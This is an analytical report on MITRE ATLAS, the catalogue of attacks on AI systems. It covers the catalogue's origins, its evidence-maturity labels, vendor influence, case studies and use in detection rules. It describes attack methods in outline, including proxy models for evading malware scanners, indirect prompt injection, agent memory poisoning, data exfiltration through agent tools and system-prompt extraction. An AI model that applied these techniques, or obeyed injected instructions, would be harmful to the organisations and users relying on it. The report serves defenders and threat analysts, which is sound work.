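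Only 5 of the 28 said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn and make judgements. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools. All 28 considered AI security important, but 6 were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and worried mostly about phishing and malware.

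The sample left out startups, and most of the 28 organisations were based in the United States or Europe. It leaned heavily towards security-conscious fields, with 10 cybersecurity companies. This makes the result more striking, since one would expect such organisations to know more than most.

Siva Kumar and colleagues then listed what defenders of ordinary networks had and defenders of AI lacked, such as detection rules in a shared format, numbered vulnerabilities and plans for responding to an attack. Defenders of AI also lacked a searchable catalogue of attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed extending ATT&CK to provide one, and asked researchers who published a new attack on machine learning to register it there. Analysts would then see old and new kinds of attack in one place.

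Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed in their proposal that ATT&CK would accept attacks known only from research. They described ATT&CK as a repository of attacks by researchers as well as by state-backed groups, which is a broader scope than MITRE itself describes.

### From the threat matrix to ATLAS

In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with 11 other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus and two universities. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) presented it as a tool for security analysts. It looked like ATT&CK because analysts already knew how to read a matrix of tactics and techniques.

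MITRE's role was to be the neutral party. In an interview that MITRE published for the launch, Charles Clancy said that organisations would share real incidents only if they trusted the collector to protect their privacy. He also thought that people often overstated the risks of AI, and that attackers typically tried other routes first.

Some of the later publicity was less careful. Microsoft had quoted a Gartner forecast that 30% of "AI cyberattacks" through 2022 would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial samples (inputs crafted to fool a model). Eidson repeated the forecast for MITRE in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, but gave the figure as 30% of all cyberattacks.

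The matrix showed techniques specific to machine learning in orange and techniques from ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix in white, according to the project's original description (MITRE, 2020). MITRE included both because some of the real attacks it had analysed used only conventional methods, some used only attacks on the model, and others combined the two. MITRE also wrote that the new matrix was "not yet part of" ATT&CK, which at least left open the merger that Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted.

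In spring 2021 the project released version 2.0 under the name ATLAS, with Palo Alto Networks and McAfee among the new participants. Christina Liaghati, one of the MITRE managers behind it, told Eidson that the project needed a stronger name "to foster even more community adoption".

### What MITRE borrowed and what it added

The first ATLAS release had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. The other two were AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

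The count was 16 again in July 2026, after falling in between. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for that month, ten of the borrowed tactics are dated January 2022. Privilege Escalation and Credential Access date from October 2023, Command and Control from April 2024 and Lateral Movement from October 2025. MITRE apparently replaced the imported tactics with its own versions and brought back the last four only when it had a use for them. For Lateral Movement, that use may have been attacks through AI agents. According to the tactic's description, agents often have more permissions than an ordinary user account, which makes them a good base for reaching other systems.

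MITRE adapted some tactics to AI more thoroughly than others. Defense Evasion in ATLAS covers avoiding AI-enabled security software, which is much narrower than the ATT&CK version. Credential Access covers stealing account names and passwords, and its description doesn't mention AI. The description of Exfiltration begins with the theft of AI artifacts or information about the AI system, so the case of the mail assistant that forwarded contracts to an outsider fits the tactic's name better than its opening definition.

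The new techniques are easiest to see in an attack on a model. Suppose an attacker wants to get a malicious file past a company's AI-based malware scanner:

| What the attacker does | ATLAS technique | Identifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the company's technical blog to learn what kind of model it uses | Search Open Technical Databases: Technical Blogs | AML.T0000.002 |
| Downloads a similar model that is free to the public | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models | AML.T0002.001 |
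| Uses it to build a stand-in for the scanner | Create Proxy AI Model | AML.T0005 |
| Alters the malicious file until the stand-in passes it | Craft Adversarial Data | AML.T0043 |
| Sends the altered file to the company | Evade AI Model | AML.T0015 |

MITRE links the first step to an ATT&CK technique for searching technical databases, but it doesn't link Acquire Public AI Artifacts to any ATT&CK technique. The company could notice the attack only at the last step, and perhaps when the attacker visited its blog.

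AI Model Access includes logins, technical interfaces, and access to the physical place where a system collects its data. Clancy's example at the launch was a sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a speed limit, an attack that requires access only to the road.

### Growth since 2021

The 2021 and 2025 figures below come from MITRE's release notes, including those for October 2021 and September 2025. The February 2026 figures come from an index of AI frameworks by the company LatticeFlow, which summarises version 5.4.0 of MITRE's data. The last row combines counts by MITRE and EC-Council from May to August 2026.

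| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| February 2026 (5.4.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| Mid-2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 | 35 | 57 |

The count of 84 techniques more likely dates from February 2026 than from November 2025, the date Vectra AI gives. The November date is hard to reconcile with the table, because an update early in 2026 added at least five techniques before version 5.4.0 came out.

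ATLAS gained 65 techniques and sub-techniques in its first four years or so, then about 58 in the eleven months to August 2026. ATT&CK's much larger Enterprise matrix gained 50 in the two years to October 2026. By the time ATLAS began growing faster, MITRE had organised a group of companies to work on it, and AI agents had become a separate subject.

### The Secure AI project

The group is the Secure AI project, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter name 16 participants in the phase that ended with the April 2026 update:

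- **Banks:** Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered
- **Security companies:** AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet
- **Technology and consulting companies:** Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft and Sopra Steria
- **Others:** HCA Healthcare, Siemens and Verizon Business

Most of these companies buy AI systems or defend them. Microsoft also builds large models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. Those three see how people attack their models across many customers, so ATLAS probably misses some evidence without them, although they may contribute in other ways.

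Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. If all of those remain in the catalogue, the project helped add roughly a quarter of the catalogue's techniques and over a third of its case studies.

The project also helped MITRE set up a faster way of analysing new incidents. In February 2026, for instance, MITRE investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team labelled the incidents with ATLAS techniques and drew the order in which they occurred. The team then looked for "chokepoints", techniques that the attackers relied on. Blocking one may stop several different attacks.

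Monthly releases let MITRE publish such findings while they are still new, but users have to keep up with more versions. MITRE also renames entries, as in September 2025, when LLM Plugin Compromise became AI Agent Tool Invocation.

Anyone can propose an entry, and the Secure AI project built new submission forms to make that easier. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) explains that the website automatically checks an uploaded case study, but only for the right file format. Deciding whether the attack belongs in ATLAS takes judgement, and MITRE publishes the result under its own name.

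### Techniques from a company that sells the defence

Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, is not among the 16 participants but has had more visible influence on ATLAS than most of them. In September 2025, MITRE adapted part of Zenity's open catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix, for ATLAS. MITRE's release notes list 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, and Zenity says 14 of them came from the collaboration. Those 14 made up an eighth of all the techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS at the time.

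The 14 entries describe what an attacker can do after reaching an AI agent. The attacker can find out which tools the agent has and what triggers it, such as an incoming email. The attacker can also plant false information in the agent's memory, which can change its behaviour in later conversations. Other entries cover searching for passwords in the documents the agent consults and making the agent send data out through one of its tools.

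Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026. Its additions included AI Service API (AML.T0096), in which intruders misuse the interfaces that connect programs to AI services. The technique was inspired by SesameOp, malware that received commands through an OpenAI service, so its traffic could pass for ordinary AI use. Another addition, AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), covers web pages designed to lure an AI agent into clicking a link or running code. Zenity's invented example is an agent that researches suppliers and follows hidden instructions on a supplier's page.

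There is a good case for letting Zenity write these entries. Its researchers spend their time breaking into agents and present the results at security conferences such as Black Hat. MITRE would have needed far longer to build the same knowledge. Because the entries are public, Zenity's competitors can also use them to improve their products.

Zenity also stands to benefit commercially from helping to write ATLAS, because it gets a head start in covering the techniques listed. It tells security leaders that alignment with frameworks such as ATLAS is becoming "a procurement signal", and suggests measuring a company's maturity partly by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques it monitors. Coverage percentages already caused problems with ATT&CK, when vendors chose only their labels, and with ATLAS a vendor also helps choose the techniques to be covered.

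The techniques can still be valid. Stealing contracts through a mail assistant is a plausible attack, and "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" is a reasonable name for it. The more likely problem is emphasis, because a company that sells protection for agents will look for attacks on agents and has little reason to study a risk its product can't address. MITRE could correct for this by seeking contributions from people who don't sell security products, and the five banks in the Secure AI project may already help.

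ATT&CK also depends on vendors, and its listed contributors include employees of most large security companies. But MITRE asks ATT&CK contributors for evidence that a real attacker has used the technique, which it doesn't always do for ATLAS. A vendor can't produce that evidence in its own laboratory.

### Should an attack that exists only in research count?

MITRE's *Contribute* page for ATT&CK rules out hypothetical techniques, "lab-only proofs of concept" and behaviour seen only in red team exercises. The 2020 design paper left room for a technique that only a red team had published. MITRE seems to have tightened the rule since then, or at least its description of the rule.

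MITRE's *ATLAS* description lists three sources: real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research". ATT&CK's current rule would exclude anything supported only by the last two. This probably explains why the merger never happened, since most newly published attacks would not have met that rule.

Without the looser rule, ATLAS would have had very little to publish in 2021, though MITRE could have waited. A better argument for the rule is that few organisations would have noticed an attack on their models. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect such attacks, and called machine learning environments "illegible" to analysts because analysts couldn't see what was going on in them. If nobody keeps the necessary records, a lack of reported incidents is poor evidence that attacks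 are rare.

Even excellent records wouldn't show an attacker practising on a stand-in model, so if MITRE required an incident report for every technique, it might have to leave out much of AI Attack Staging.

Attackers can also read research papers. Academics often publish working code with a new attack, so criminals may be able to use it soon afterwards. A company designing an AI system would rather know about a weakness before someone exploits it, while the design is still easy to change.

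The objection is that research has no natural limit. Mikel Rodriguez, who ran MITRE's AI centre at the time of the launch, said that people who try to imagine every possible vulnerability will "never get anywhere", and promised threat models grounded in real incidents. Academics choose attacks partly because they are new or interesting, which is a poor guide to what criminals will do. Researchers have long favoured adversarial examples, yet when Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, only 2 chose adversarial examples and 10 chose poisoning. Those answers reflect worry more than experience, but they show that researchers and defenders can have different priorities.

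A company with a small security budget could therefore spend it defending against attacks that never happen. ATLAS's resemblance to ATT&CK makes this more likely, because readers who know ATT&CK will tend to assume that an entry in the same format describes something attackers do.

Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique Feasible (shown in research), Demonstrated (shown on a realistic system) or Realized (used in a real incident). This is a sensible compromise, because defenders can filter the matrix for attacks that have happened and designers can still look at all of it. But people can ignore the labels, and when a vendor claims to cover a certain percentage of ATLAS, a laboratory attack counts as much as a real one.

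ATT&CK may also take over some of the best-documented attacks. Under its entry rule, each AI-focused technique in its October 2026 release should be backed by evidence that real attackers have used it.

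## How much of ATLAS rests on attacks that happened?

Probably between a third and a half of the techniques in ATLAS have been used in real attacks. In MITRE's data file for July 2026, 57 of the 143 techniques and sub-techniques numbered up to AML.T0090 are labelled Realized, meaning that a real attacker has used them. If EC-Council's total of 170 is right, the share for the whole catalogue would be 34% if none of the 27 newer entries were Realized, and 49% if all of them were.

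MITRE sorts ATLAS case studies into incidents and exercises, but the totals in its release notes combine the two. ATLAS had 57 case studies in August 2026. Some of them are research exercises, so ATLAS records fewer than 57 incidents.

### Three levels of evidence

MITRE defines technique maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. It has three levels:

- **Feasible:** researchers have made the technique work in an academic or other research setting.
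- **Demonstrated:** the technique has proved effective in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration "on a realistic AI-enabled system".
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used the technique "in a real-world incident" that targeted an AI-enabled system.

The table counts the labels on the 143 entries in the July file.

| Level | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
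| Realized | 37 | 20 | 57 | 40% |
| Demonstrated | 36 | 35 | 71 | 50% |
| Feasible | 4 | 11 | 15 | 10% |
| All | 77 | 66 | 143 | 100% |

Only a tenth of the entries in ATLAS rest on research alone. The largest group consists of attacks that authorised testers have carried out successfully on realistic systems. ATT&CK would probably exclude most of that group, because its current entry rule excludes behaviour seen only in red team exercises.

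ATLAS labels 48% of its techniques Realized, compared with 30% of its sub-techniques. That makes sense, because it is easier to confirm the general kind of attack than the exact method. But a technique's Realized label can make a particular form of the attack look better established than it is.

For example, MITRE labels LLM Prompt Injection and its direct form as Realized. It labels the indirect form, with instructions hidden in an email or a website, as only Demonstrated, along with AI Agent Tool Invocation. By these labels, the two central steps of the attack on the mail assistant at the start of this report have worked in tests but not in a recorded incident. A vendor that sells protection against that attack could still truthfully say that MITRE lists prompt injection as Realized.

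### The evidence is best for ordinary intrusion methods

MITRE links 27 of the 143 ATLAS entries to a technique in ATT&CK. Of those 27, 17 (63%) are Realized, compared with 40 of the other 116 (34%). The best-documented parts of ATLAS are therefore those that defenders already knew from ATT&CK, such as phishing, stolen accounts and attacks on public servers.

In one kind of theft, attackers steal a company's cloud credentials, check which AI services the credentials open, and resell the access through a commercial proxy service. The buyers want the AI model, and the victim presumably gets the bill. But because the attackers reach the model with stolen credentials, a defender who watches for unusual logins has a fair chance of catching them without knowing how the model works.

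The evidence is weakest for AI agents. Fifteen of the 143 entries apply only to agents, and 3 of them are Realized:

- AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool
- User Execution: Poisoned AI Agent Tool
- Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation

All three entries can describe an attack through a malicious tool, a program that gives an agent an extra ability but secretly serves someone else's purposes. In the first, MITRE cites a tool for the email service Postmark that stole its users' messages. The same incident would fit the other two, so all three labels may be based largely on one case. Of the remaining 12 agent entries, 11 are Demonstrated and 1 is Feasible.

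These figures leave out the newest part of the catalogue, which includes more entries on agents. AI Service API, for example, has a number above AML.T0090 and was inspired by real malware. The share for agents could therefore be higher in the full catalogue.

### Some of the labels are misleading

Command and Scripting Interpreter is one of the most common techniques intruders use, but ATLAS labels it only Demonstrated. It gives OS Credential Dumping the same label, even though ATT&CK documents plenty of real attacks that used each technique. The likely reason is that Realized requires an incident that targeted an AI system. A reader who doesn't know that definition could take Demonstrated to mean that nobody has used the technique in a real attack.

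Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is a more serious case. MITRE labels it Feasible, the lowest level, even though its description of the technique cites several real frauds. In one, a fake video call with a chief financial officer reportedly cost the engineering company Arup $25 million. MITRE may have reasoned that the fraudsters deceived an employee and not an AI system, in which case the technique can never be labeled Realized, no matter how many companies lose money to it. Or MITRE may not have updated the label, since it added the entry only in April 2026.

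The mistake matters in practice because users of the ATLAS website can now filter the matrix by maturity. Cunningham and Dotter present the filter as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats. A company that used it to show only Realized techniques would not see the deepfake fraud.

Two nearly identical entries also have different levels. Extract LLM System Prompt is rated Feasible, while Discover LLM System Information: System Prompt is rated Demonstrated. Both cover an attacker who obtains the hidden instructions a developer has given a model. The descriptions differ in emphasis, but it's hard to see how the second could have worked on a realistic system if the first had worked only in research.

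Other techniques may never become Realized because defenders can't see them. Verify Attack and Create Proxy AI Model are both only Demonstrated. In Verify Attack, an attacker checks that an attack works, which takes very few queries or just an offline copy of the model. Attackers may use both techniques regularly without victims having anything to report.

These examples all make the evidence look weaker than it is, but the labels can also make it look stronger. A technique needs only one incident to reach Realized, the top level, so the label doesn't show how often an attack happens or how much damage it does. Some Realized entries, such as Generate Deepfakes, mainly describe attackers who use AI as a tool. A technique's record also doesn't identify the incident that justifies its level, so a reader who doubts the label has to search the case studies.

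Even so, the maturity field is an improvement on ATT&CK, which has no equivalent. Anyone who filters the matrix by maturity should still read the descriptions of the techniques the filter removes.

### ATLAS has no attacker groups

Much of an ATT&CK technique's credibility comes from its procedure examples, which tie it to a named group, program or campaign. One such example is Volt Typhoon's use of wevtutil. According to MITRE's release notes, version 20 of ATT&CK has 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns across all its matrices. That is four more groups and two more campaigns than in April.

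ATLAS has no equivalent of any of these records. ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, a copy of the project's technical description from spring 2026, lists the data's contents as tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. A case study identifies the attacker only by a description, such as "two individuals" or the name of a research team, and that structure has no record that collects what one attacker did across several attacks.

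ATLAS's closest equivalent to an ATT&CK procedure example is a step in a case study. Since October 2021, ATLAS technique pages have shown how the technique was used in the case studies, with text drawn from those steps (MITRE). The pages look much like their ATT&CK counterparts, but the attacker in an example may be a researcher.

The lack of groups limits what defenders can do with ATLAS. With ATT&CK, a bank can compare its defences with the techniques of a group that attacks other banks. A bank worried about its AI systems could look up techniques in ATLAS, but it would have to guess which ones its likely attackers prefer.

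MITRE has a good reason for not tracking groups in ATLAS, because analysts usually need several related attacks before they can track a group, and most of the attacks in ATLAS appear to be isolated. When a known group attacks an AI system, though, MITRE could link the case study to the group's ATT&CK page without creating a new kind of record.

### What four case studies document

The evidence behind individual case studies varies enormously.

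The evasion of Proofpoint's email filter is a research exercise from 2019. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, then at Silent Break Security, noticed that the filter wrote its machine-learning scores into the headers of the messages it processed. They collected the scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and used the copy to learn what kind of message would score well. Then they got such messages past the real product. ATLAS has entries for the main stages, including Discover AI Model Outputs, which covers scores that a product reveals unnecessarily, and Train Proxy via Replication.

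Pearce and Landers carried out the attack and reported it themselves, so nobody had to infer any of the steps. There is no documented harm to a customer. The case has better evidence for its technical steps than most real incidents do, but it can't show that criminals would go to the same trouble.

The **facial-recognition fraud against a Chinese tax system** is a real incident. Two people bought other people's photographs and identity details, used software to animate the photographs, and used modified phones to send the tax system these videos instead of the camera image. Once the system accepted the faces, they set up a shell company and issued fake tax invoices. The AI security team at Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, reported the case to MITRE.

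The harm is much better documented here, though the amount is less clear. According to MITRE's record, the pair collected $77 million, but press reports on the prosecution gave roughly the same sum as the value of the fake invoices, so the pair probably kept a good deal less. The prosecution also supports the basic account of how they did it. Outsiders can't check the finer technical steps against the tax office's records, and the case study doesn't show which check failed. The recognition model may have matched each face to the right person, in which case the weak point was the test for whether a live person was in front of the camera.

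Microsoft's incident response team found the SesameOp malware in July 2025 while investigating an intrusion, and Microsoft published its report that November. The malware collected encrypted commands from an OpenAI service for developers, ran them on the victim's computer and left the results on the service for the intruders to pick up. *MITRE Corporation*, a third-party profile of MITRE's work on AI, lists SesameOp as case study AML.CS0042 in the January 2026 release of ATLAS.

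Microsoft analysed the malware's code, so those steps are well established. It also reported that the intruders had been in the network for months. Microsoft inferred from how the malware worked that its purpose was long-term espionage. It didn't name the victim or say what the intruders took.

SesameOp is a real incident, but it is an odd fit for ATLAS. The intruders needed a service that the victim's network would trust, and another popular cloud service might have worked as well. They didn't deceive, poison or copy a model. Under a strict reading of "targeted an AI-enabled system", the case wouldn't make a technique Realized. If MITRE counts it anyway, it is reading the definition more loosely than it seems to have for deepfake phishing.

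MITRE did the analysis itself in the **OpenClaw investigation** of February 2026. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense mapped patterns of incidents across the open-source software surrounding the OpenClaw agent, rather than a break-in at one company. According to *MITRE Corporation*, the work produced seven new techniques and included a case study, AML.CS0050, and a software flaw, CVE-2026-25253.

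A numbered flaw shows that an attack is possible, not that anyone has carried it out. Two entries that MITRE created ten days before the report suggest that the evidence is mixed. Malicious Link describes, among other things, an agent that accepts connections from any website without checking where they come from. MITRE labels it Demonstrated, but labels Poisoned AI Agent Tool Realized. It's unclear how much harm was done in total, or how far real attackers got along the sequences that MITRE drew. The report's title also refers to the "likeliest" techniques, which is partly a forecast. Forecasts are useful to defenders, but ATT&CK's catalogue would not include them.

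Of the four cases, only the tax fraud clearly shows criminals deceiving an AI system for profit, and they relied more on a modified phone than on knowledge of machine learning.

### Why are there so few incidents?

One explanation is that attackers have easier options, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022). A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would affect a model's answer. Many attacks in the research literature calculate it to find the smallest change that fools the model. Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers mostly don't do this. In one example, the makers of phishing pages got past an image-based detector with crude changes, such as altering a company's logo.

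The paper is now several years old and predates the spread of AI agents, but the ATLAS labels still fit it remarkably well. Craft Adversarial Data, the technique of altering an input to fool a model, has five sub-techniques:

| Sub-technique | What the attacker does | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-Box Optimization | Calculates the best change with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Optimization | Searches for a good change by querying the model | Demonstrated |
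| Black-Box Transfer | Calculates the change on a stand-in and tries it on the target | Demonstrated |
| Manual Modification | Changes the input by hand until something works | Realized |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | Adds a signal that a poisoned model responds to | Demonstrated |

Only the method that needs no mathematics has a recorded incident. This may be partly because a victim who finds an altered file can't always tell how the attacker chose the alteration. Still, two classic research attacks on privacy are also rated only Feasible. One works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and the other reconstructs the data from the model's answers. Thieves may not need either attack, because they can usually try to steal the database itself.

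News reports show a similar pattern. The Japanese technology site @IT reviewed entries from August 2024 to August 2026 in the OECD's public AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Of about 9,900 entries, about 240, or roughly 2%, involved an attack on an AI system. Only some of those 240 involved real misuse with confirmed harm.

The monitor has no category for attacks on AI, so the 2% comes from the article writer's own classification, and another reader might arrive at a different number. The database covers every kind of trouble with AI, including discrimination and accidents such as a drowning detector that failed at a public swimming area, so the figure doesn't mean that 2% of cyberattacks involve AI or that 2% of AI systems come under attack.

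The figure of 240 may be more informative than the percentage, because it is more than four times the number of case studies in ATLAS, which had been collecting them since 2020. Not all of the 240 would qualify as case studies. Some describe hazards that could have led to harm but didn't, and others probably lack the necessary detail, since newspapers have little reason to explain an attack step by step. But the gap suggests that MITRE hasn't run out of incidents to examine.

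@IT also found that attackers targeted what the AI system takes in and what it can do, rather than the inside of the model. They used familiar methods such as abusing permissions, tampering with suppliers' software and demanding ransoms. This agrees with the ATLAS labels, in which the entries shared with ATT&CK have the best evidence.

The record may also be thin because victims don't notice attacks. A server crash produces an error message, but according to @IT, an AI system keeps working as designed when an attacker manipulates its answers, so the incident leaves no trace in the records unless the person who receives the answer spots the mistake. Victims who do notice may prefer to keep quiet, as most victims of ordinary intrusions do, since a company gains nothing by announcing that its assistant sent its contracts to a stranger.

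### MITRE's attempt to collect private reports

MITRE set up the AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 to address the last of these problems. Organisations could confidentially report an attack on an AI system, and MITRE would remove identifying details before sharing the report with other participants. The idea followed from the role of trusted collector that Clancy had described for MITRE four years earlier.

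The Center for Threat-Informed Defense promoted the sharing initiative in a webinar with Liaghati and Baker, but there is little public evidence of its results. Cunningham and Dotter's May 2026 summary of the Secure AI project doesn't mention the initiative or give the number of reports MITRE has received.

The silence doesn't prove that the initiative failed, because it was meant to be confidential. Some of the 20 or more case studies that the project helped to add could have started as private reports, or few companies may have reported anything. MITRE could show which is true by publishing the number of reports each year, which wouldn't identify anyone. Until it does, the initiative adds nothing to the public evidence for ATLAS.

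### Is ATLAS just young?

A defender of ATLAS could reasonably answer that ATT&CK also began with few documented attacks. When MITRE published it in 2015, most victims did not disclose attacks, and the procedure examples accumulated over years. A critic who judged ATT&CK by its evidence at the time might have dismissed a catalogue that later became the standard.

Attacks on AI also seem to be becoming more common. The number of attacks in @IT's count rose over the two years, and most of the cases with confirmed harm occurred in the second year. @IT links this to the spread of AI agents, which is plausible because an attacker gains much more from hijacking an assistant that can send email or make payments than one that can only answer questions. But companies also ran many more AI systems in the second year, and journalists were paying more attention, so the rise doesn't show that any one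 system became more likely to be attacked.

Comparing ATLAS with ATT&CK's early days also makes ATLAS look better than it should. ATT&CK grew out of the Fort Meade exercises, in which a red team imitated known intruders on MITRE's own network, and MITRE started tracking groups a year after publishing it. ATLAS has been public for more than five years and still has no groups. This is probably not MITRE's fault, because security companies had spent years investigating network intruders and publishing what they found by 2015, but nobody had a comparable stock of reports on attacks against AI.

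If the optimists are right, the 11 agent techniques that were only Demonstrated in July should start moving up to Realized fairly soon. They include changing an agent's configuration and finding out which events trigger it. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so anyone can check how many have moved. If most are still Demonstrated in a year or two, even though companies have given agents far more access by then, it will be harder to argue that ATLAS records few real attacks because it is new.

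## How widely do security vendors and analysts use ATLAS?

Several security products now include ATLAS identifiers, and most of the evidence for this is from the past two years. But there is little public evidence that analysts or buyers would act differently without the identifiers.

### Four levels of use

"Using ATLAS" can mean anything from naming it on a web page to rejecting a product because of it. The table lists four levels of use, using an invented security company and a bank that might buy its product as examples.

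| Level | Example | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mention | The company's blog lists ATLAS among useful frameworks | The writer has heard of ATLAS |
| Published mapping | The company lists the ATLAS techniques its product detects | Somebody compared the product with the catalogue |
| Built-in identifier | The product's alerts carry labels such as AML.T0051 | Analysts can search and sort alerts by ATLAS technique |
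| Dependent decision | The bank rejects the product because it can't detect AML.T0051 | ATLAS changed what somebody did |

Decisions that depend on ATLAS matter most, but they are the hardest to see from outside because a bank, for example, rarely publishes its reasons for turning down a product. Mentions are the easiest to count, but counting them would exaggerate adoption because mentioning ATLAS takes almost no effort. *AI Threat Landscape 2026*, from the AI security vendor HiddenLayer, names ATLAS in one sentence alongside half a dozen other frameworks and initiatives, with no technique identifiers.

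Vectra AI's long guide to ATLAS took more work, but it is evidence of marketing rather than use. Vendors publish such guides partly to attract people searching the web for an unfamiliar term, so a large number of guides could just as well mean that most readers don't know ATLAS yet.

A mapping is better evidence, though one person can produce it and nobody else has to use it. In autumn 2026 Infosecurity Magazine described RAID-AI, a free tool for assessing how well a company's AI systems would withstand ransomware. Users can map attacks to ATT&CK, ATLAS or a list from NIST, the US standards agency, but the option doesn't show that anyone chooses ATLAS.

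Threat reports from large vendors would be more informative about how widely ATLAS is used. If companies such as Microsoft and Google regularly put ATLAS identifiers in their incident reports, analysts elsewhere would have a reason to learn them. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often these companies do so.

### ATLAS tags in detection rules

Elastic, Splunk and Sigma all publish detection rules, and Elastic's have the clearest ATLAS labels. An independent index of public rules, detection.fyi, lists at least eight Elastic rules that have ATLAS tags and are dated between 23 and 27 October 2026. The dates seem to mark each rule's latest revision, so some rules may be older.

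| What the rule detects | ATLAS tags |
| --- | --- |
| One Amazon cloud account calls AI models from three or more countries | AML.T0012, AML.T0091, AML.T0091.000 |
| One Amazon cloud account calls AI models from two places too far apart for the time between the calls | AML.T0012, AML.T0091, AML.T0091.000 |
| A Google cloud account calls AI models from a network it hasn't used recently | AML.T0012 |
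| Someone gives an account rights over Google's AI service | AML.T0012 |
| An account reads the keys to Microsoft's AI service for the first time in a week | AML.T0055 |
| An AI coding agent runs a command that destroys cloud systems or accounts | AML.T0053, AML.T0101 |
| A program, possibly from a malicious software package, opens a developer's secrets and then contacts a cloud service that can hand out credentials | AML.T0010, AML.T0010.001, AML.T0055, AML.T0083 |
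| An unsigned program or a common scripting tool contacts an LLM service | AML.T0096 |

The first five rules look for stolen or misused access to cloud AI services. The security industry calls this theft LLMjacking. ATT&CK already has labels for stolen accounts, so the ATLAS tags mainly add that the target was an AI service, which analysts can already see from Elastic's "GenAI" tag.

ATLAS adds more to the rule about coding agents. Elastic cites a malicious release of the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer as an example of an agent that attackers could steer into wiping a developer's cloud account. An analyst who saw only the deletion command might blame the developer. The tag for AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) gives the analyst a reason to check what the agent had read beforehand.

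None of the eight rules has the tag for prompt injection, though an older Elastic rule for Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, does.

Few rules have ATLAS tags so far. In June 2026 detection.fyi listed 24 Elastic rules in its LLM category, but three of those use a language model to sort alerts and don't detect attacks on AI. Elastic has claimed "well over 1,000" rules and signatures mapped to ATT&CK. The ATLAS figure may have grown since June, because Elastic's *Prebuilt detection rules reference* listed at least 23 rules for Bedrock alone in November, though some of them may not have ATLAS tags.

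Elastic also treats the two catalogues differently in its product. Its rule for AI tools that open password stores, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, lists ATT&CK tactics in their own field with links to MITRE's website, but lists ATLAS techniques only as tags, alongside labels such as "OS: Linux". Elastic's *Prebuilt rule catalog* is organised by ATT&CK tactic and directs customers to a view of their ATT&CK coverage. Customers could search for the ATLAS tags, but would probably have to build an ATLAS coverage map by hand.

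The tags aren't stable yet, either. Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* detects AI tools contacting unfamiliar websites. Version 5 of the rule has the tag T0086, without the AML prefix that distinguishes ATLAS numbers from ATT&CK's. By version 7, Elastic had changed the tag to AML.T0072, a different technique, but the rule's reference link still led to AML.T0086.

The reference link is slight evidence that whoever wrote the rule had read the ATLAS entry and did more than add a tag. It doesn't show whether they wrote the rule because of the entry or looked the entry up afterwards.

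There is less evidence that Splunk uses ATLAS. It groups its detections into stories, and most entries in its list of stories give ATT&CK tactics. The entry for the story on abuse of generative AI, dated 15 October 2026, has "N/A" instead. The detections inside that story may have their own labels, but Splunk evidently didn't use ATLAS to label the story in the list.

Splunk users can also install an app by GIC Engineering Consultants with rules arranged by ATLAS technique. The rules are all off by default. One of them, for bulk generation of content with AI, has a number that the consultancy invented because it found no matching ATLAS technique.

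Sigma matters more, because its rules aren't tied to one product. Sigma's *Tags Appendix* (2024) sets out the standard tags for these rules. Sigma added tags for the Summiting the Pyramid scores in November 2023 and for D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, in August 2024. The change log lists no new ATLAS tags in 2023 or 2024, although ATLAS was already three years old by 2024. Sigma may have added some since.

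### Threat-sharing platforms and the code repository

Organisations use MISP, an open-source platform, to share information about attacks. CIRCL, the Luxembourg incident response centre that helps run the project, had added the ATLAS techniques to MISP's data by November 2024. Analysts can now pick an ATLAS label from a list when describing an incident, instead of typing the identifier by hand.

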